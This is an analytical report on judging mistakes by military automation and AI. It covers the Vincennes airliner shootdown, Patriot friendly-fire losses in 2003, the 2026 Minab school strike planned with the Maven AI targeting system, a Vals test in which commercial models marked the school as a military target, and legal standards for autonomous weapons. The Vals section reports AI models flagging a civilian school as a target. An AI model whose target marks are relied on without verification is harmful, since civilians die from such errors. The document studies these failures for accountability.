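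The threshold rule gives a rough idea of how sure Rogers needed to be. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. If Rogers feared a similar loss and all lives count equally, he needed to be about 89% sure that the aircraft was not an airliner carrying 290 people. If he feared losing his whole crew of roughly 400, the figure falls to 42%. A captain may fairly give his own crew's lives extra weight, and Rogers could not have known how many passengers there were. Still, a presumption of hostility sets a threshold far below both figures.

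The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless. He noted that it would not pass close to his ship, that it was emitting no radar signals, and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Some of his crew had identified it as a civilian flight. He is a useful reference human, meaning someone whose performance we can compare with that of the person we are judging, but his position was easier because he was about 18 miles away, was not fighting gunboats, and did not have the aircraft heading for him.

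Crowe mainly blamed Iran for allowing an airliner to fly into a gun battle, and called the pilots' failure to answer the ship's warnings significantly negligent. A separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, was less critical of the pilots. It found that the airliner had no radio for the military distress frequency, on which the Vincennes sent about half of its warnings. The only civil air traffic frequency the warships could monitor was the civilian distress frequency, so they could not hear the pilots' routine conversation with controllers. Even Fogarty thought the American warnings ambiguous. Of the warnings sent on the civilian frequency, only the last, from the Sides, gave the airliner's transponder code, from which the pilots could have known at once that the warning was meant for them. It came in the final minute or so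 before the launch.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on the merits. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not accept legal liability, so the case left open when a mistake of fact excuses a state that uses force.

### Two aircraft classified as missiles

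Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

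Early on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming directly at the battery. The crew queried its IFF (identification friend or foe) system and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

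The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected what Iraq was known to have. It criticised the rules of engagement for the same weakness. It also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

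Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew had no cockpit warning of it. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was returning.

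The board could not determine when the Tornado's IFF had failed, even with the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from witnesses on both sides. Ground crew had tested the system before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any query during its mission.

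US Central Command gave a shorter account. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules without negligence. The two accounts are compatible. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin said in a statement recorded in Hansard (Caplin, 2004) that the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". A crew can obey a bad rule without being negligent, but more of the responsibility then falls on whoever wrote the rule.

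After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley says it was a false track, later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare and had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

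The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, in which the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a repost of a news story, quotes the official summary more exactly: the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and staff broke procedure in doing so. That wording fits Hawley's account, and if he is right, nobody decided to fire. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that human approval of each engagement works as a natural fail-safe. The standby rule was meant to restore that fail-safe, but it worked only if the person giving the order knew what the order would do.

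An Army board recommended a reprimand for the fire director because he had not destroyed the missiles in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. White's father said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after the pilot saw them launch. Central Command disciplined nobody, and the father, who had flown in combat, said he did not want anyone disciplined.

### How much trust was too much

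The Patriot crews had more reason to trust the computer than the outcome suggests. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles in the war, at least eight of them successfully. With the F/A-18 included, nine of the ten objects that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were missiles. (This excludes false tracks that crews ignored, a number nobody has published.) Failing to fire could also kill many people. In 1991 a software timing error stopped a Patriot from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. If a missed missile kills 28 people and a wrongful shot kills one pilot, the threshold rule favours firing whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 3%.

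The anti-radiation classification deserved much less trust. The Defense Science Board mentions no engagement with a real missile of that kind, and the British board thought planners could have narrowed the criteria using what they already knew about Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties with up to 60 Patriot units watching them, which the Defense Science Board estimated gave the system millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Even a tiny error rate would produce some friendly-fire deaths, and that was predictable before the war.

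Early studies that Hawley worked on found Patriot's automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it failed in unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told units not to use it that way. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on it. Hawley says he warned against this in 1992, without effect. He has an interest in the matter, since his account vindicates him, but the British board and the Defense Science Board both reported that the Army trained operators to trust the software. It would therefore be unfair to call that trust a personal failing of the crews.

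These reports are weaker evidence on how much trust contributed to the errors, because investigators study the shots that went wrong and not the cases where a crew trusted a correct classification. The Defense Science Board also admitted that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. Its full report is classified.

In the F/A-18 case, the crews trusted one another as well as the machine. Two batteries and the command centre each reported a missile, and each report made the others more confident. If the same interference or software weakness had misled both batteries, the second report added little evidence. Similarly, on the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the coordinator's claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The coordinator had been announcing it on a channel that many of the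 crew could hear.

### The final decision and the earlier ones

The Vincennes crew misreported altitude data that the ship's computer had right, whereas the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from their system. Considered alone, the Vincennes case might suggest that crews should defer to the computer, and the Patriot cases might suggest the opposite. The Defense Science Board recommended more human oversight and control for Patriot, but the Vincennes had plenty of people in control, and they introduced the errors.

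In both cases, a useful check would have compared the report of a threat with a source that did not share its weakness. On the Vincennes, the adviser had such a source on his own console and had time to look at it, so his conduct in the final minute is harder to excuse than Rogers's. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable source. They had queried the IFF, and the equipment that might have given them a second view of the airspace was in transit. They could still have waited, but their training and rules favoured firing, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real. Most of the fault in that case seems to lie with the people who chose the classification criteria and sent the battery into action without all its equipment.

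Earlier choices mattered on the Vincennes too. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, given that officer a radio to manage as well, and filled the vacated position with someone less experienced. Fogarty found that this reduced the reassigned officer's ability to assess the aircraft for himself. The Navy had also sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, so it missed two of the usual exercises for the region. American ships there had too little current information about airline schedules and routes.

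Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed". *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that this sets the bar too low, because software can meet every technical requirement and still fail the people who have to use it. It blames procurement practices that let operators try a system only when it is too late to change the design. Crowe had partly anticipated this criticism. After visiting a mock-up of the ship's control room, he recommended that the Navy redesign the displays and consider showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This would have been an inexpensive precaution in 1988, and the designers had years to think of it.

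## The Minab school strike: judging a commander who relied on AI-supported targeting

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American intelligence had apparently kept listing its building as part of the base for years after the two had separated.

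As far as anyone outside the Pentagon's inquiry knows, this was not an autonomous strike. Unnamed officials say the target went through the military's usual stages of review, which traditionally involve analysts, lawyers and commanders, so a person seems to have approved it. Staff had earlier prepared the target list with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that uses AI to combine more than 150 kinds of data. People disagree about how much Maven contributed to the mistake.

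The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had minutes at most to decide. The Minab school was in a fixed location, so American planners could have checked the building at any time in the previous decade.

### The reasonable commander

The law of war judges an attacker on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers often trace this rule to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through Finnmark, in northern Norway, in late 1944. He expected Soviet troops to follow and had his men burn the province's buildings so that the pursuers would find no shelter. The pursuit he feared never came. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction may well have been unnecessary. It acquitted him on that charge anyway, because he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" on the conditions as they appeared to him. (It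 convicted him of other crimes.)

That wording resembles the honest-belief test in English criminal law. Later courts have required more than honest belief. In the Galić case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Under this test, a commander who avoided looking for information cannot plead ignorance. The tribunal that tried Rendulic noted that the cold and the short winter days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, which gave him a better excuse than most.

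Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. "Feasible" means practicable with the time and resources at hand. The United States never ratified the treaty, but these duties bind it as customary law, according to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026). The Pentagon's Law of War Manual defines them more narrowly. It requires diligence, and under it a mistaken strike is not in itself a violation. Since 2023, however, it has also required American forces to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, the opposite of the presumption made on the Vincennes.

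An attacker can therefore break the law in two ways, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, treats them separately. Attacking a civilian building violates the duty to aim only at military targets, although the United States excuses an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. Failing to verify the target is a violation even if the attacker sincerely believed it was lawful. In practice the two overlap, because it is hard to call a belief reasonable when the attacker skipped an easy check. Whether a reasonable mistake also excuses the state is a separate dispute.

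### How the school came to be a target

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite pictures reviewed by Human Rights Watch, Kumar's employer, show that a wall went up between the school and the base in 2016. Just Security reports that the watchtowers were also removed and three public entrances opened. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website with photographs of girls in uniform.

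The fullest account of the targeting is a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged comments about them, but in a system not connected to the main database planners use for targeting. The site's old classification stayed in place. In February 2026 that classification was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and the resulting recommendations for the first day included the site.

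The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, gave a different account of the intelligence. It said the United States had information suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, because an outdated military label would have made a report of a commander's visit easier to believe. They still call for different checks. A recent photograph could have corrected the label. It could not have shown that the commander was absent, but it would have shown planners that an attack on him might kill many children.

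Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact. This answers a defence of the strike quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, where a journalist said the school was for the children of Guard personnel and that its location showed how Iran uses civilians as shields. The location would explain much of the harm if a missile aimed at the base had gone astray, but little if planners aimed at the school. An attacker must still take precautions when the other side puts civilians near a military target.

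Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon told Bloomberg the incident remained under investigation and declined to say more. The State Department does not consider the UN report credible.

All the death tolls depend heavily on Iranian sources. The UN mission reports more than 150 dead, including around 120 schoolchildren, and Bloomberg reports the same total, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, while the Asser Institute's legal commentary *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), published in March, gave at least 175. The United States had confirmed none of these figures when Fox News reported on the inquiry that month. Iran shut down the internet on the day of the strike, which prevented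 Amnesty International (2026) from speaking directly to witnesses and victims' families. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead to details on body bags and caskets. The exact total remains uncertain, but it does not affect whether the attackers took enough care.

The evidence for the other facts varies in strength:

| Question | Documented by pictures or public statements | Reported by unnamed officials | Unknown |
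|---|---|---|---|
| Who fired? | A Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war, struck the adjacent base that day | American forces hit the school | Whether two or three missiles hit it |
| What was the building? | A school, walled off from the base in 2016 | An analyst logged changes to the site in 2019 | Whether anyone who approved the strike knew of them |
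| Why was it on the list? | The United States has published no explanation | Outdated intelligence classed it as a Guard facility | What part the report about a commander played |
| What did AI do? | Palantir denies that its software was at fault | Some staff relied too much on Maven | Whether Maven's AI ranked the site or only displayed it |
| Who approved it? | American doctrine requires people to review targets | It passed through the usual stages, but no civilian-harm specialist reviewed it | Who gave approval, what they saw and how long they took |

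### What planners could have checked

The easiest check was to look at a recent satellite picture. Commercial companies sold such pictures, and nothing suggests that Iran had hidden the school. A search for the school's name would have found its website. Planners could also have checked whether the strike would fall during school hours. It came after ten in the morning on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran.

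Anyone who makes this argument now has the advantage of hindsight. A painted playground looks unmistakable once we know that children died there, but an analyst working through hundreds of sites might have missed it. The best reply is the 2019 log entry, which, if the officials are right, shows that an analyst noticed before the strike that the site had changed. That analyst is a useful reference human, but the published account mentions only "modifications", so we don't know whether the analyst recognised a school.

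That entry was available to the commander only in the sense that the American government had it. Targeting staff did not ordinarily consult the system that held it. The captain of the Vincennes also missed information that his own side had, but he was in the middle of a battle. In the Minab case, the United States had about six years to connect the two systems or pass on a note, so ignorance of the entry is a much weaker excuse for the organisation, even if it remains a fair one for an officer who joined the process in February.

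American planners also knew that outdated data could cause deadly mistakes. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it had relied on an outdated map. Just Security treats old database entries as a known risk in targeting, since buildings such as factories and barracks change use over the years. The Minab mistake was therefore a foreseeable type of error, even though nobody could have predicted which building it would involve.

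### Pace and staffing

The strongest defence of the officers involved is that they had too little time. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to officials, the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for choosing targets. Maven cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to several minutes.

As a rough estimate, suppose a basic check, comparing a target's entry with a recent picture, takes 15 minutes. Checking a thousand targets would then take 250 hours, which is a little over three working days for ten analysts or more than six weeks for one. Saving more than 150 lives would have easily justified that work, even if it had uncovered only this one mistake.

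Those staff numbers are close to the real ones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. Besides reviewing images, the teams mapped where civilians lived and worked and suggested less risky ways to attack. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine. Nobody on the remaining team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials had decided to keep the team out of planning. Bloomberg also reported that such a review might not have caught the error. The cuts are therefore a plausible contributing cause, but no published evidence establishes more than that.

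Much of the haste was also a choice. The United States and Israel started the war and picked the day. They had a military reason for speed, which was to cripple Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and a long delay might have cost American lives. But without delaying the war, planners could have struck the buildings they had checked and left the others until someone had looked at them. The published record gives no reason why this building could not wait, unless planners believed a senior commander was inside.

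People at each level of authority could therefore have done something different about the problem. A targeting officer with a few minutes for each site could perhaps have opened one picture or asked for the entry's date. A senior commander could have dropped unverified sites from the first wave. The defense secretary could have kept the reviewers. Kumar quotes commentators who say that the duty to gather information can run up the chain of command because a senior commander can take steps that a junior one can't. It seems right to judge the targeting officer by what was possible with the staff that remained after the cuts. But the people who made the cuts and set the pace can't fairly use the resulting shortage as an excuse.

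Timing also matters in judging the later missiles. Just Security describes three missiles in rapid succession, the second of which hit a prayer room where the head teacher had moved the pupils. Fox News reported two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the missiles arrived within moments of each other, nobody could have learned anything from the first in time to stop the next. Forty minutes might have been long enough for someone to see that the building was full of children, but only if American forces were watching it. None of the published accounts settles this.

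### Relying on a database or a recommendation

A commander who approves hundreds of targets has to rely on other people's work. Admiral Crowe made the same point when he defended the captain of the Vincennes. The law does not require a general to study every photograph, so some reliance on a database must be reasonable.

How much a commander should trust a target entry depends on what the commander has reason to believe about it. An entry for a fixed site that someone confirmed last month deserves a lot of trust, but little if nobody has reviewed it for a decade, and a commander who cannot tell which is the case should ask. American doctrine requires current target data and directs targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources, so they should not simply accept a label from a database. Just Security argues that Central Command's officers, its lawyers and whoever gave the final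 approval shared the duty to verify the Minab site.

Having several reviewers gave less protection than it might seem, because a lawyer checking whether a building is a lawful target will approve it if the file calls it a naval facility. If five people approve a site based on the same label, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single approval. The matching reports from the two Patriot batteries had the same weakness. A current picture of the site would have been valuable because it would not have depended on the label.

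Maven may have made this weakness harder to notice. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, and it is not clear why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that users often understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Relying on Maven to check the age of an entry would look much more reasonable if a trainer or a manual had told the staff it would do so, and the fault would then lie with whoever gave the assurance. Without any such assurance, they had little reason to rely on it for that.

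The accounts of AI's part in the strike seem to conflict. In March, officials thought it unlikely that an AI targeting tool had originated the error. In September, officials on the inquiry complained of too much reliance on AI. Both would be right if the false label came from people at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Central Command's staff then treated it as checked because it had passed through Maven, which would be another case of undue trust in automation. Just Security suggests that the software may have "laundered" an old mistake by making it look like the result of fresh analysis.

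After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has already flagged some inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. American courts generally do not let claimants use a later repair to prove negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs, but they may allow it as evidence that a precaution was feasible if the other side denies it. It seems sensible to treat the new function the same way. The function suggests that Palantir could have built an automatic check before the war, though it doesn't show that anyone had asked for one.

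### The Vals test

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) offers some evidence on whether an AI model would have recognised the school if someone had asked it to look. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, tested 14 of them from eight developers. One of the three exercises used real satellite photographs of Minab.

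IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes how Vals tested the models on public photographs from 2024 and 2025 that showed the wall between the school and the base. Vals asked the models to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, and sometimes limited them to three targets. It counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside the building's outline.

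When told that the images were real, Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%), according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that this was double the rate of any model from another company. OpenAI's three models never marked the school.

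American forces reportedly used Claude for targeting in the war, but the Vals test does not show that anyone used Claude or any other tested model in this strike. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* points out that Vals tested commercial models, not any versions that companies may supply to armed forces. Vals says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real American military work.

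The 69% figure comes from 32 trials, so the model's true rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 82%. All the trials concerned one school in an unusual place, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would mistake other schools for military buildings. A box drawn around the whole complex could count as marking the school, even if the model had not singled it out. OpenAI's zero is also ambiguous, because a model that marks few targets or declines the task also avoids marking the school. It would help to know how often trained analysts make the same mistake with the same pictures.

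Even so, the result is relevant to whether an attacker could rely on such a model's recommendation. Suppose the model marks 90% of military buildings and 69% of schools like this one. If a building is equally likely to be a military building or such a school, a mark raises the chance that it is military from 50% to only about 57%. A commander who knew those figures could hardly treat the mark as verification, and one who didn't should have asked for them before using the model this way. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

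The test also differs from the real case because it gave the models pictures in which the wall was visible. The reported failure at Minab was that nobody in the chain compared the label with a recent picture. A better model would not have helped unless someone had given it a recent picture.

### Careless or reckless

The case that someone failed to take a feasible precaution is strong, and it relies mostly on documented facts: a fixed building, a wall several years old and pictures that anyone could buy. In a statement on 2 April, more than 100 international law experts based in the United States called the strike a likely violation of the law of war and said it could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

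Recklessness is harder to establish, because it normally requires that the person knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. The UN mission found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Just Security had judged in March that the facts then known fell well short of showing the intent that the International Criminal Court's treaty requires. It described a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law as more realistic, since that offence can be based on negligence. Kumar replies that several international courts and commissions have treated recklessness as enough for a war crime, though she accepts that scholars disagree and that the American military usually requires a deliberate act.

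They disagree partly about the law and partly about what the planners had to know. If the test is whether someone suspected that this particular building might be a school, the published evidence is thin, because the one reported warning was in a separate system. If it is enough to know that a hurried list probably contains errors, the case is stronger. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 entries are dangerously out of date. A commander who knows this and approves the whole list unchecked can expect to hit about ten wrong buildings, even though he doesn't know which ones. The UN mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use, so its finding does not mean that a prosecutor could convict anyone.

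The Pentagon's inquiry might settle some of this. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead it. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By September the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, but the Pentagon had not released its report. In November the Pentagon still said the investigation was under way, according to Știrile ProTV. Outside lawyers, including Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, have had to work from the available evidence.

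Amnesty International wants the inquiry to examine how AI may have been used in gathering intelligence, choosing the target and taking precautions. A decision log from Maven would help most if it recorded the date of the intelligence behind each entry and which pictures each reviewer opened. A reviewer who opened a recent picture of the playground and approved the strike anyway would have to explain why. If nobody opened one, investigators would need to find out whether the reviewers knew nobody had, or whether each assumed that someone else or Maven had already checked.

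## Proposed tests for errors by military AI: the state, the commander and the weapon

At Minab, people chose the target and had time to check it. Several legal scholars have considered how to judge a weapon that fires by itself within seconds. Their answers are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical case.

A warship is patrolling off a busy coast during a standoff with a rival state. At six in the morning its captain switches the air-defence system to automatic mode. At ten a small drone six kilometres away turns towards the ship. The system scores it as 90% likely to be hostile and shoots it down before anyone on the bridge can react. Nobody dies, but the drone was a civilian craft that an uninvolved third country was using to survey fish stocks.

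Whether firing was reasonable also depends on how bad each error would be and how reliable the score was. Suppose the navy considers a successful attack on the ship fifty times as bad as the loss of one uncrewed craft. Under the threshold rule, it should then fire whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%. But a mistaken shot might also start a war. If that risk makes the two errors equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. The score of 90% puts the chance of an attack well above that if it was calibrated for this coast, but perhaps not if the training data contained too many hostile drones.

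### Mistaken self-defence

The UN Charter bans force between states in Article 2(4) and preserves a right of self-defence in Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". No attack occurred here, so on a strict reading the ship's state has broken the Charter, however careful it was. The little state practice that exists points towards a more lenient reading. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Several other governments, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Brazil, seemed to agree.

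The usual lenient test excuses a state's error if the state acted in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested limiting the excuse to on-the-spot reactions that leave no time to deliberate. That limit is hard to apply to an automatic system, which reacts on the spot but follows a rule that its designers had time to deliberate over.

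For such a system, most of the evidence of reasonableness therefore dates from before the ship left port. A reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it in development and in realistic conditions, and review whether it can comply with the law of war. It would also make sure the system uses force only when necessary and in proportion to the attack.

Under a more demanding version, the state would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers attack it, and run it against an opposing autonomous system. Supporters can argue that reasonableness already includes these checks, because a mistaken war would do so much harm. If governments think the checks go beyond what a reasonable state would do, they could instead adopt a higher standard, an "abundance of caution", which requires them. Under either standard, the state that fired should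 have to show that it took enough care, because nobody else has its training data and test results.

The check against an opposing system matters because two systems can each follow a plausible rule and still start a fight, a problem that testing each one alone might not reveal. Suppose one state's underwater drones approach another's and use sonar to identify them. The second state's drones jam the sonar. The first state programmed its drones to treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, while the second programmed its drones to fire back at anything that shoots near them. The second state's drones sink the first's, although neither government wanted a battle.

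The warship's state would have a good defence under the basic standard if it had tested the system on small civilian drones that turn towards ships, and the system had rarely fired on them. Its defence would be poor if all its test targets had been missiles and military aircraft. The state would probably fail the higher standard, because survey craft often change course and thorough testing should have covered that.

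An abundance of caution could make a defensive system hold fire during a real attack. This is a good objection to raising the firing threshold but a weak one to extra testing, which mostly takes time and money. The larger problem is that "very high confidence" has no agreed figure, so a government could choose one that its system already meets.

### Force without fault

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that a state can break the ban on force without being at fault. Most writers think a breach requires intention, and those who have looked at the point closely usually mean an intention to use force against the state that was hit. On that view, the warship's state could escape responsibility because it meant to stop its rival and had no hostile intent towards the third country.

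Buchan draws some of his evidence from the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which China called a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". Other scholars reply that China never specifically alleged a breach of the ban on force. Buchan concedes this, but notes that China said its embassy had been "attacked" and that Russia and Iraq cited the UN Charter. He also relies on recent government papers about cyber operations, none of which makes intention or negligence a condition of a breach. Australia and New Zealand, for instance, count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected".

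This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a government that leaves fault out of a paper on cyber operations has not necessarily rejected it for mistaken self-defence. Buchan's practical argument is stronger. He argues that if the ban required fault, it would have gaps where autonomous systems are likely to go wrong, such as when a warship's air-defence system shoots down an aircraft after misidentifying its owner.

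Buchan uses a two-part causation test to limit responsibility. First, the harm must not have happened but for the state's conduct. This is easy to show here because the drone would have survived if the state had not deployed the system. Second, a reasonable state must have been able to foresee the harm. Buchan prefers foreseeability to tests of whether the harm was "direct" or "proximate", which he considers too narrow or too vague.

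Foreseeability differs from negligence because a state can foresee a harm, do everything reasonable to prevent it, and still be responsible when it happens. Buchan imagines a state that plants a virus in the isolated network of a nuclear plant and tries hard to confine it there. A technician accidentally releases the virus, and it does damage abroad. The state is responsible because an escape was foreseeable despite the precautions. A state would not be responsible if its surveillance drone crashed in freak weather that no forecast had predicted. This limit gives little protection to a state that deploys a system without adequate testing, because almost anything the system does counts as foreseeable.

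Under this test, the 90% score counts against the warship's state because, taken at face value, it implies that one in ten such shots will hit something harmless. A government that let the system fire at that score could hardly call the result unforeseeable. Careful testing would help the state show that it had acted reasonably, but it would also document the error rate and so make the mistake easier to foresee.

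The state could still make two arguments. It could argue that the shot was not serious enough to break the ban, which Buchan thinks covers only sufficiently serious force. The loss of one uncrewed craft may fall below that threshold, though the loss of a crewed aircraft probably would not. The state could also plead self-defence, since Buchan's argument concerns the ban and not this exception to it. A court could combine the two approaches by treating the shot as a use of force regardless of fault and then requiring the state, which has the evidence, to prove that its mistake was reasonable. However, this would revive much of the inquiry into fault that Buchan wants to avoid. Some scholars would also have the state pay for the drone even if its mistake was reasonable, which seems fair because the third country did nothing to cause the loss.

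### Mistakes of fact in war

Now suppose the same ship fires the same shot during a war. The law of war forbids directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects, a rule known as the principle of distinction. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) points out that it is surprisingly unsettled whether a mistaken attack breaks this rule.

Some scholars think that an attack can breach the ban on attacking civilians even if the attacker didn't intend to hit them. The basic rule in Additional Protocol I doesn't mention intention, while the provision on the most serious violations does, which suggests that the drafters included intention where they wanted it. Others reply that nobody can "direct" an attack at civilians without meaning to hit them. A few decisions support this second reading. In 2005 the commission that settled claims between Eritrea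 and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but it did not find Eritrea responsible because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle as a ban on intentional attacks. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions.

Pacholska considers it defensible to say that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the principle, but she rejects one popular argument for that view. Some scholars infer that such mistakes are lawful because states often compensate the victims without admitting liability. States pay on the same terms after obvious violations, so the payments are weak evidence that the mistakes were lawful.

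Pacholska tests this on a case she invented. An automated system guards a military base near the front. Villagers fleeing an attack on their homes approach the base through dark fields, carrying machetes for protection. They ignore lights and recorded warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and he authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without that confirmation. Pacholska finds no breach in the first version, assuming that the commander could not feasibly have done more. She finds a breach in the second because whoever deployed the system had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

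The system fires on the villagers either way, but the failed check still matters because sentries would recognise fleeing villagers on some nights. A commander who skips the check loses that chance to spare them. The breach comes from the missing check, not from the missing human. If the autonomous system had used a second sensor, independent of the first and as good as the sentries' eyes, it would be harder to explain why only the autonomous version was unlawful.

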